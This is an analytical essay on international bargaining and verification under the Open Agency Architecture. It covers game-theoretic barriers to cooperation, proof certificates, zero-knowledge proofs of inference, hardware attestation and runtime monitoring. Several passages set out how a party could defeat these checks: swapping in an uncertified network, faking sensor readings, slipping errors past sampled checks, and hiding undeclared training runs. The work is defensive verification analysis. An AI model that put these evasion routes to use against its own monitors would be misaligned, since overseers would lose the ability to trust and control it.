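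Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose X can sell emergency power to Y, but only X knows what supplying it would cost and only Y knows what it is worth to Y. No procedure can guarantee a sale whenever Y values the power more than it costs X, if the two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, either state may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best procedure completes a sale only when the gap is at least 25. The states would therefore fail to trade if the power cost X 40 and was worth 60 to Y. Overall, a sale would be worthwhile half the time but would happen only 28% of the time.

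Political scientists give similar reasons for war. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom quote the argument that both sides would usually gain if the expected loser compensated the expected winner without fighting. One explanation for why states still fight is that a state has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both.

OAA has one useful defence against lying, which is that the parties write their desiderata before training. Y would have to put its lie in a formal statement of its interests before it knew that Q would exist, and the table shows that if Y got the size of the lie slightly wrong, it could lose more than it hoped to gain. The defence weakens with each renewal because Y learns which policies are available.

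X and Y could also avoid the conditions of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. If both were certain that any agreement in a given range was better than a race, a fixed division within that range would work without either revealing a private value, though it might miss a division that both would have preferred. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that parties can sometimes divide a jointly owned asset efficiently despite private information, if they begin with roughly equal shares. A joint AI project with equal ownership might therefore be easier to bargain over than a project that one state already controls.

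### When one side is growing stronger

Even an honest bargain may fail if the balance of power is about to change. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions, rational states can find settlements they both prefer to a costly fight. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to states approaching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In its example, a strong state has an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the disputed goods are worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10, both sides do better than war with any division that gives the strong state between 70 and 90.

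But neither state can rely on the other to respect this division later, because no authority above them enforces their promises. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it causes preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong. The rival's growth alone would not cause such a war if the rival could make a binding promise not to exploit its new strength.

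Suppose that X and Y expect AI to produce 100 units of benefit this decade and 400 over the following decades. Today each would have an even chance of winning a fight for all of it, but from next decade X would win 90% of the time. Each side would lose 20 units by fighting, whether or not it won. If Y attacks now, it expects half of 500, minus 20, or 230. If Y waits, X might give it all 100 units from this decade. But X could then expect 90% of 400, minus 20, or 340, from a later fight, so it would leave Y at most 60 of the 400. Y can therefore get at most 160 by waiting, so it attacks now.

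An even division would give each state 250 and avoid the war. X would promise this today, because it also expects only 230 from a fight now. Y knows that X will have a reason to break the promise next decade, even if X makes it sincerely.

Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism causes preventive wars, attacks prompted by the advantage of striking first, and conflicts over things that affect later bargaining power. His example of the last is the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. AI bargains could contain many concessions of this kind. If the grid controller in the example supplied more power to X's data centres, X could train better AI systems and demand a larger share at the next negotiation. Y might accept P for its immediate value and then get worse terms in every later bargain.

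According to the LessWrong essay, commitment problems contribute more than private information to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. This seems plausible, since even complete information about X's programme would not reassure Y if it showed that X would soon be able to dictate terms. States can respond by avoiding deals that shift power quickly, or by compensating the declining side with something it keeps. For example, X could hand over computing hardware at the start instead of promising to share its profits in 20 years. X might refuse, because Y could use the hardware against it.

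### A week or several decades?

The deployed policy could itself make a promise binding. If neither state could alter it or switch it off, it would keep delivering Y's share after X had become stronger. This is the best argument for keeping the top-level policy in place for the "number of decades" davidad mentions, but he chose that range to balance the harm of locking in a policy against the time researchers would need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment.

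A long fixed term protects Y only while X prefers to stay in the agreement. In the grid example, Q gives X 7. If X's fallback rises to 5 and the states have fixed Q for 20 years, X stays and Y keeps its 6. If they instead bargain again under Nash's rule at each renewal, Y's payoff falls to 4.8. If X's fallback rises to 8, however, X would gain by breaking a fixed agreement, and Y would be left with 1. Renegotiating would keep X in the agreement, because the states would choose P with a probability of 19/24, which is worth about 9.4 to X and 2.8 to Y.

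A long stated term may not keep rivals in an agreement. The 1972 treaty that restricted American and Soviet missile defences had no end date, but it let either party withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. An AI policy could be harder to leave if it ran infrastructure that a state could not easily replace. That would make a state's promise to stay more credible, but any mistake in the policy would also last longer.

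A short term, such as the one week that Kolly and Segerie give as an example, lets the states punish cheating by refusing to renew. Suppose X could get 20 in one week by cheating instead of 7 by cooperating, and Y would then end the agreement. X gains 13 at once and loses 6 in every later week, so X does worse by cheating if it expects that the agreement would otherwise last at least three more weeks. With a single deployment of several decades, Y has no early renewal to refuse.

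This deterrent fails if one week of cheating gives X a decisive lead, because X then no longer needs another bargain. It works better for a power grid than for a race to superintelligence. Weekly talks would also give each state 52 chances a year to make threats or demand a larger share.

The parties could give the bargain and the policies deployed under it different expiry dates. They might fix the bargaining weights and starting values for ten years but deploy each policy for only a week. A faulty policy would soon end, and a state that grew stronger could not use each renewal to reopen the whole bargain. They would also need a default in case a renewal fails. If the grid lost its controller, the state better able to survive a blackout could dictate terms. A basic policy that both states had already approved would reduce that leverage.

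Kolly and Segerie's version of the plan has another way out of the bargain, because people can delete the high-level policy and repeat the earlier steps if it malfunctions. Whoever has this power could claim a malfunction in order to renegotiate, so rivals would have to agree on who may use it and on what grounds. Giving each state this power would protect better against faults, but it would also give each a veto during the term.

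### Outvoted on a vital interest

OAA's review vote gives states another reason to stay out. A correctly calculated bargain leaves every party at least as well off as its fallback, but a state cannot be sure the solver has the right numbers. Suppose Y has a secret AI programme that makes its real fallback 3, while the solver uses 1. P is worth 2 to Y, so it looks like an improvement but would actually leave Y worse off. Y could not explain its objection without revealing the secret, and X and an ally could outvote it. With a veto, Y could refuse without giving a reason.

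The 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy shows how much this can matter. The United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic activity, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules could not use a veto in the United Nations Security Council to escape punishment. The Soviet Union, which had few allies in the United Nations and could expect to lose votes, insisted on keeping the veto. It also wanted atomic weapons banned before the controls began. The order of the steps was a commitment problem too, since the plan required the Soviet Union to trust that the United States would disarm later. The talks reached a deadlock, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

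The American objection to a veto was also reasonable, because a country that can veto its own punishment has less reason to obey. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the general trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* in 1962. Requiring more people to agree to a decision makes it less likely to harm any of them against their will, but harder to reach. If each party independently approves 95% of sensible proposals, two parties with vetoes will pass about 90% of them, and 20 parties only about 36%.

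A veto also lets a party demand payment for its consent. Suppose five states would each gain 10 from an urgent repair to the deployed policy. One of them could threaten to block it and ask for most of the others' combined gain of 40. If all five tried this, the repair might not happen in time.

The parties could limit these drawbacks by allowing vetoes only over deployment, armed forces and changes to the voting rules, and deciding routine repairs by weighted majority. Changes to the voting rules belong on the list because a veto gives a rival little protection if a majority can vote to abolish it. A state should not be able to veto a finding that it has broken the agreement, because the veto would then protect violators, as the United States objected in 1946.

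Kolly and Segerie mention a technical arrangement that could act as a narrower veto. Several policies would run together and act only when they agreed, as aircraft use three computers to guard against a fault in one. X and Y could each supply one of these policies. Neither could direct the system alone, and neither would have to vote publicly against every doubtful action. The system would need a safe fallback for when the policies disagreed, and a fast-moving emergency might leave no time to choose one.

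Limited vetoes seem unavoidable for a few great powers, because they would probably refuse to join without them, and a bargain that excludes the most capable AI developers cannot end the race. But giving every member of a coalition of 20 or more the same veto would make the system too slow to govern anything urgent.

### The 2024 case for cooperation

In an appendix to the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gives a simple model of when states would cooperate out of self-interest rather than goodwill. Two players each choose between mainstream AI and "safe design", which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period ends. He asks when it can be a Nash equilibrium for both to choose safe design, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their choice alone.

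He sets the value of winning the race using mainstream AI at 1 if there is no accident. Losing to such a winner is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to everyone. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and safe design has a 0.6% chance. A player who is alone in choosing safe design has only a 5% chance of winning. If a player using safe design wins, the loser still gets at least 99% of the winner's value, because the winner would share control and benefits.

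The price of safe design is delay. If it takes T years, and yields a fraction α₀ of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime, the fraction of total value that remains is

α = α₀ × (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts future value by about 5% a year. Dalrymple hoped that after a successful programme T would be ten years and α₀ 16.9%, which makes α about 66%. The payoffs are then:

| Own choice | The other chooses safe design | The other chooses mainstream AI |
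|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.28, for example, is a 50% chance of no accident multiplied by the average of 1 and 0.1. Neither player gains by switching alone if both choose safe design, since 0.51 is less than 0.66, or if both choose mainstream AI. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Safe design is the better choice only for a player who is at least 57% sure that the other will choose it too.

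The thesis's chart shows how the game changes with the length of the delay and its effect on AI's value. Dalrymple put perceptions at the time at 30 years and 3% of unconstrained AI's value, which produces a deadlock in which even joint safe design is worth less than a race. With a shorter delay, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. He expected a successful programme to move perceptions to 13 years and 6%, which would make the game a stag hunt.

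This is the basis of his claim that a delay under 15 years, with more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way, would make cooperation an equilibrium. His formula is slightly stricter, since 5% is enough for only about 14 years and a 15-year delay needs almost 9%.

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple puts the sustainable delay at about 12 years and adds that the players must be able to tell whether others are following the same path. He also expects a lower discount rate to allow a much longer wait. Under the formula, a rate of 1% a year would let the players wait nearly 70 years even if safe design earned nothing in the meantime.

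The assumed 50% chance of an accident matters more. Dalrymple chose it as the "minimally confident" figure, not as a measurement, and he notes that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is low enough. With his other numbers unchanged, that happens when a government puts the risk below about 34%. At 10%, a state that raced while its rival chose safe design would expect a payoff of 0.89, against 0.66 from cooperating. In his governance note, leaders needed to see only a "nontrivial" chance of catastrophe in a race, but in this model they need to see a chance of about one in three for cooperation to hold.

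The players in the model are also equals. If X expected to win a race between two mainstream programmes 80% of the time, it would still do better with joint safe design, but it would need to be 69% sure that Y would cooperate, instead of 57%. Each player also chooses only once, whereas a real state could begin with safe design and switch later. On this point the formula is more encouraging than Fearon's argument. After five of the ten years, the remaining delay is shorter, so continued cooperation is worth about 0.80 and defection still only about 0.51, as long as neither the perceived risk of an accident nor the balance between the players has changed.

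In a stag hunt, a scientific consensus would be valuable even if it bound nobody, because it would give each state a reason to expect the other to cooperate. But the programme's plans for international work began with friendlier countries. An updated version of the 2024 thesis proposed joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing, particularly with countries whose researchers are exempt from Britain's security clearance scheme for sensitive subjects. Those countries include the United States but not China.

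The programme turned to resilience in 2026 because Ammann thought a timely consensus had become less likely. Dalrymple seems to have gone further. According to a description of his July interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he no longer thinks global coordination around safe AI use is plausible. The interview's title also gives his estimate of the probability of AI doom as 5%. That estimate can allow for efforts to prevent disaster, so it differs from the accident risk in his model. But a government that used 5% for the accident risk would be in a prisoner's dilemma, well outside the range in which the 2024 argument works.

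The turn to resilience has a similar effect on the model. If better defences cut the risk of a catastrophic accident from 50% to 30%, the value of an unrestrained race would rise from 0.28 to about 0.39 for each state. Both would be safer than before if they had no agreement. But a state whose rival chose safe design would now expect 0.70 from racing, slightly more than the 0.66 it would get by cooperating.

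## What could each side check afterwards?

In Dalrymple's game, a state does better by choosing safe design only if it is fairly confident that its rival has chosen it too. It therefore needs evidence of what the rival has built and is running. OAA would produce many records, and the table lists what a state that distrusts the others could learn from each. The plan's documents describe most of these records, but the table's assessments of them are inferences.

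| What remains | What a distrustful state can confirm | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| World model and edit history | Which assumptions the proof uses and who approved them | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Specification | The exact wording of every limit | Whether a vital demand is missing |
| Proof certificate | That the policy meets the specification in the model | Whether the world behaves like the model |
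| Proof checker | That it accepts only valid proofs | Whether somebody has tampered with the computer running it |
| Bargaining computation | That the solver followed the agreed formula | Whether the other states reported their values honestly |
| Random draw | That nobody picked the result | Whether the lottery was a fair bargain |
| Identity of the deployed network | That its digital fingerprint matches the network in the proof | Whether that network is really giving the orders |
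| Observations during operation | That events so far fit the model | Whether the readings are genuine, or a rare disaster is still to come |

A state can check most of these records by copying files and running its own programs. Checking becomes difficult when a file has to stay secret or a record has to match something physical.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate supports one precise claim:

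for every P in K, P(the history breaks S when π is in charge) ≤ p

Here π is the policy, K is the credal set of the world model, S is the specification and p is the tolerated probability. In words, the policy breaks the specification with probability at most p under every distribution in K. If developers retrain the policy, or reviewers widen the credal set or reword the specification, the parties need a new certificate or a proof that the old one still applies.

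Dalrymple takes the idea from certifying algorithms, whose answers come with evidence that is easy to check. Suppose somebody claims that 8,051 is not prime. Finding its factors takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the claim. The check works even if the factors came from an enemy or an unreliable machine.

A certificate for a controller can work similarly. One kind gives every state of the model a danger score. The score must be 100% once a blackout has happened and no more than the tolerated limit at the start. From any state before a blackout, under every distribution in the credal set, the average score one step later must not exceed the current score. If these conditions hold, the probability of a blackout cannot exceed the starting score.

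Suppose that states X and Y want to confirm the 3% limit for a winter of two months, and that an AI system proposes these scores:

| State of the grid | Score | Worst case in the coming month | Average score a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of December | 3% | 0.5% chance of a blackout, 10% chance of a strained grid in January | 2.9% |
| January, normal | 1% | 1% chance of a blackout | 1% |
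| January, strained | 15% | 15% chance of a blackout | 15% |

The December figure is 0.5% × 100% + 10% × 15% + 89.5% × 1%. No average exceeds the score beside it, so the limit holds. If the AI system had given a strained January a score of only 5%, the last row would have failed. So a dishonest system can waste the checker's time with bad scores, but it cannot make a false proof pass.

A realistic model has too many states to list, so the score would have to be a formula or a second neural network. Ammann hopes that AI systems will train such "neural certificates" for systems where people could never write one by hand, and that checking a certificate will be far easier than finding one. The checker would still have to confirm the inequality over whole regions of states at once, which is harder than the arithmetic in the table.

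X and Y could each write a checker from the same published rules and run it on their own computers. If the two programs gave different results for a certificate, at least one would be faulty. Ammann wants the programme's own checker to run in parallel, close to the AI that writes the proofs, so that the AI gets quick answers. Rivals would probably want a slower, simpler program for the final check, because optimizing for speed adds code that they would have to trust.

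### How large a network can software verify?

To check the scores, a program must determine what the policy would do in every state, which is difficult when the policy is a neural network. Kolly and Segerie's figure of a million neurons described the best methods of 2022 and is not a guide to present limits. It is also hard to compare with newer figures, which often count parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For example, a network with three inner layers of 1,024 neurons has about 3,000 neurons but 2.9 million parameters.

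*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a network of this size with CROWN, a method that underlies many leading verification tools. CROWN works through the network layer by layer, calculating upper and lower limits on each neuron's value that hold for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. It took 0.44 seconds to run on the network.

CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons in each. By that formula, a network with inner layers ten times as wide, and about 220 million parameters, would take about seven minutes. Computing time may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the looseness of the limits CROWN computes, which can prevent it from confirming a true claim. A method that always settled the question would have to solve an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows an efficient general way to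 do that.

The property in these tests was also much weaker than anything OAA needs. Local robustness means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. For a grid controller, it could mean that a slight error in one demand reading does not change which line the controller switches off. OAA would need a limit on the harm from thousands of connected decisions, starting from every plausible condition. Verifying local robustness for a network of a given size is no evidence that anyone could verify such a limit for that network over a whole winter.

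Dalrymple offers a way to avoid proving much about the large network. Before each action, a fast verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier finds a problem or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The proof is by induction. At every step, either the new action leaves the backup able to recover, or the backup takes over from a position where the previous check showed it could.

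This would suit rivals because X could keep its large neural network secret while Y inspected only the backup, the verifier and the switch between them. But the neural network could then take only actions that the backup could recover from. Engineers know how to shut down part of a power grid safely, but nobody has an equivalent backup for an AI system that has just given a government bad advice.

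### Open tools and secret weights

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wants the modelling and checking tools to be public, so that different actors can verify certificates from "each other's AI systems". But he wants the trained networks kept in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of their weights, because success in the machine-learning work would also make AI easier to misuse.

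An ordinary checker needs the network's weights to verify a certificate about it. If X hands them over, Y can copy the system, retrain it without the safety limits, or search for inputs that make it fail. If X refuses, Y has to trust X that the certificate is about the right network. Ammann raises the same problem, asking how a party that did not produce a proof can know that the proof pertains to "the system in question".

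The states could put the weights on a jointly guarded computer, let each side run its own checker there, and release only a yes or no answer. This needs no new mathematics, but both sides must trust the computer. In a footnote, Dalrymple suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. He says the amount of computation they require is substantial but declining.

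For the robustness of X's secret controller, the method of Zhong and colleagues works roughly as follows.

1. X and Y agree on the claim, including the network's general design, the chosen input and the size of the changes that it must withstand.
2. X publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a sealed envelope, it does not reveal its contents, and X cannot later replace them with something else.
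3. X runs the verification in private and commits to the intermediate results, such as the limits on each neuron.
4. X proves that these results follow from one another. Equations cover the multiplications, and entries in public tables cover steps that are not simple arithmetic.
5. Y's software checks the proofs against the commitments and accepts or rejects the claim.

Y can check an equation between numbers it cannot see because X encodes the numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If Y checks the equation at a point chosen at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false equation has less than one chance in 10³¹ of passing. X masks the polynomials with random numbers, so Y learns nothing about the weights from the values X reveals. X can calculate the random point by hashing its own commitments, so the two states do not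 need to exchange messages.

CROWN replaces each neuron's curved response with straight lines above and below it, and Y must check that each line stays on the correct side of the curve over a whole interval. Testing many points isn't enough, because a line could cross the curve between them. Zhong and colleagues show that for common S-shaped curves, it is enough to check four points: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

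### What these proofs cost in 2026

Proofs of inference, which show that a particular network produced a particular output, cover the largest networks in this field. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proofs for a language model with 32 billion parameters and described FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that handles one with 400.7 billion.

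| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA, from Zhong and colleagues | Small changes to one input leave the answer the same | 2.9 million | 4 to 6 minutes on one processor core | 17 to 32 MB |
| Sable | The network produced a given text, for a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | The network gave a particular next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | 19 MB |

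Sable and FlashProve could help Y confirm that X's approved network issued an order, but they would not show that the order was safe. PANDA proves a claim about many inputs at once, which is closer to what a safety certificate would require, but the network it used was about 140,000 times smaller than FlashProve's. An earlier system for related guarantees could handle only about 100 parameters.

The proofs seem practical for decisions that are not urgent. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. At that ratio, if a controller needs one second to schedule tomorrow's power stations, the proof would take less than a minute. Y could check one of these proofs in about 19 seconds on a single processor core, without having the weights.

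Secrecy is less complete than readers might infer from the table. Solberg states that Sable is not zero-knowledge and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. PANDA's design also hides the weights, but its tests used versions without this protection. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adding it would raise the proving time by a small constant factor. Y would still learn the network's architecture unless X padded it with dummy layers.

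The proofs also concern a slightly different network from the one developers normally run. Ordinary AI hardware rounds its results, and the rounding can change with the order of the calculations. Sable therefore replaces the original network with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. X and Y would have to verify, bargain over and deploy the whole-number version, because a safety proof for the original would not cover it.

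In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) tries to prove the outputs of language models as companies already serve them, without changing the arithmetic. One version took about 450 seconds of graphics-processor time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song has not finished the mathematical argument that this version reveals nothing secret.

ARIA funds a project on this problem, *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification*. ARIA lists its leaders as Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham and Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Giacobbe has also worked on neural certificates, so the team has experience with both safety proofs and keeping them private. The project ran from April 2025 to September 2026, according to the University of Birmingham's project page, which gives no results. The most useful result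 for OAA would be a private proof that a controller, even a small one, stays safe over many steps.

### Is the approved network in charge?

X could obtain a valid certificate for one network and then run another. If X has published a commitment to the approved weights, Y can ask for proofs of inference showing that X's decisions came from those weights. Proving every decision would take a lot of computation, so Y might choose decisions to check at random. If X used the wrong network for 1% of decisions and Y checked 300, Y would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a single order at the wrong moment could do the damage before Y checks it. For the most dangerous actions, such as disconnecting a city, the switch should therefore work only when the order comes with a valid proof.

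Less demanding checks exist for less critical decisions. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores a fingerprint of a language model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, *TOPLOC* detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. But the verifier needs a copy of the model, so rivals would have to run the check on the jointly guarded computer.

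*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check based on sampling. The prover commits to the weights and to every neuron's output. The verifier then follows a random path backwards through the network and tests whether each neuron's output is consistent with the weights and the outputs of the neurons that feed it. If a tenth of all paths contained an error, a check of 50 random paths would miss it about once in 200 attempts. A forger who could confine the error to a few paths would be much harder to catch.

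Another option is hardware attestation, in which a chip with a secret key signs a record of the software and weights loaded on it, and Y checks the signature. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof of the whole calculation, but Y must trust the company that made the chip. Y must also believe that X cannot extract the key, even though X has the chip in its own building and may have a national laboratory to work on it.

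James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple have proposed a stronger version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor would monitor each AI chip and enforce agreed rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The design would be open to inspection, and the parties could update the rules. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Dalrymple (2025) similarly argues for privacy-preserving checks in AI hardware to build trust and limit misuse. Rivals could each take apart and inspect a random sample of the chips, but they would also need to know that the remaining chips came from the same production line and that nobody had altered them since.

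The 2024 thesis includes, as a stretch goal, a more modest tool that would compile a verified network into a package, with high assurance that the package carries out exactly the function in the proof. This would guard against accidental translation errors. X could still install a different package, so the states would also need attestation or inspection.

### When the world departs from the model

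Even the right network can be dangerous if the model behind its certificate is false. Dalrymple's main remedy is runtime monitoring, in which software compares incoming data with the safety proof's assumptions while the system operates. Suppose the model allows at most a 1% chance each day that the grid becomes strained, and it is strained on six of the first 100 days. Under the model, the probability of six or more strained days is less than one in 1,000. Y would then have a good reason to stop relying on the certificate, even if there had been no blackout.

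Monitoring during normal operation, like the forecasting records of rival models, provides little evidence about rare disasters. The monitor can still check for early signs of a disaster, such as a transformer that is hotter than the model allows, if someone has identified the sign and installed a sensor.

A demand missing from the specification is harder to detect. In the earlier example of hospitals with electricity but no water, a monitor that recorded only what the specification mentioned would have reported no problem. The parties should collect some information outside the specification, including complaints from the people affected, and let human reviewers end a deployment because of it. Hardware attestation would only confirm that the network causing the harm was the approved one.

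X could also feed the monitor false readings. On a shared power line, each state can measure the flow at its own end. If the line normally loses 2%, and X reports sending 400 megawatts but Y receives 360, the engineers know something is wrong. A sensor that signs its readings would stop X from altering them on the way, but not from heating a thermometer or connecting a meter to the wrong wire. For equipment deep inside X's territory, Y would need inspectors, or seals and cameras like those international inspectors use at declared nuclear sites.

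Continuous monitoring worsens the conflict with secrecy, because a detailed stream of readings would expose the weaknesses of X's grid hour by hour. X could run the monitor itself and send Y only an alarm and a proof that the software had processed the signed readings correctly. Y would then depend on the sensors and their seals without seeing the data.

### Systems that nobody declared

All the checks so far apply only to systems that X has disclosed. X could run a verified grid controller and also train a much more powerful AI system in a building that Y does not know about. OAA's founding documents give no method for finding such a project.

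Proofs about training cannot rule out undeclared networks, even if X supplies one for every network it declared. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, produces certificates about the outcome of training a language model. Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds, however long the training lasted, because the proof covers only one pass through the finished network.

Research on verifying international AI agreements therefore focuses on physical traces, above all the specialised chips that large training runs need. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors would sample chips and compare their snapshots with the developer's account of its training, while supply-chain checks would track who owned the chips. If X used 2% of its declared chips for a secret project, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98%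 of the time. A chip missing from the register cannot be sampled, so the completeness of the register matters more than the size of the sample.

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten methods of detecting unauthorised training and secret data centres. Some, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and whistleblowers, need no cooperation from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres and chip factories need that state's permission, and other methods need special features in the chips. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its power supply and cooling. The methods work less well if developers learn to train dangerous systems with fewer chips, or spread the work over many small sites, or if X steals a trained network and only has to run it.

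This work now draws on several fields. In May 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought more than 100 researchers and engineers to a workshop in San Francisco on how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the topics included formal verification, zero-knowledge proofs, repeating a developer's calculations, and taking physical measurements with analogue sensors. Such measurements could reveal activity that a chip's own software had failed to report.

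Imperfect inspections can still support cooperation. Suppose Y thinks there is a 50% chance that X is cooperating. If an inspection had a one-in-four chance of exposing a secret project, a clean result would raise Y's confidence to 57%, the level at which safe design becomes the better choice in Dalrymple's model. If Y started at only 20%, the inspection would need to catch cheating just over 80% of the time to reach the same level. X could also start a secret project after an inspection, so the inspectors would have to return before the project could give X a decisive lead.
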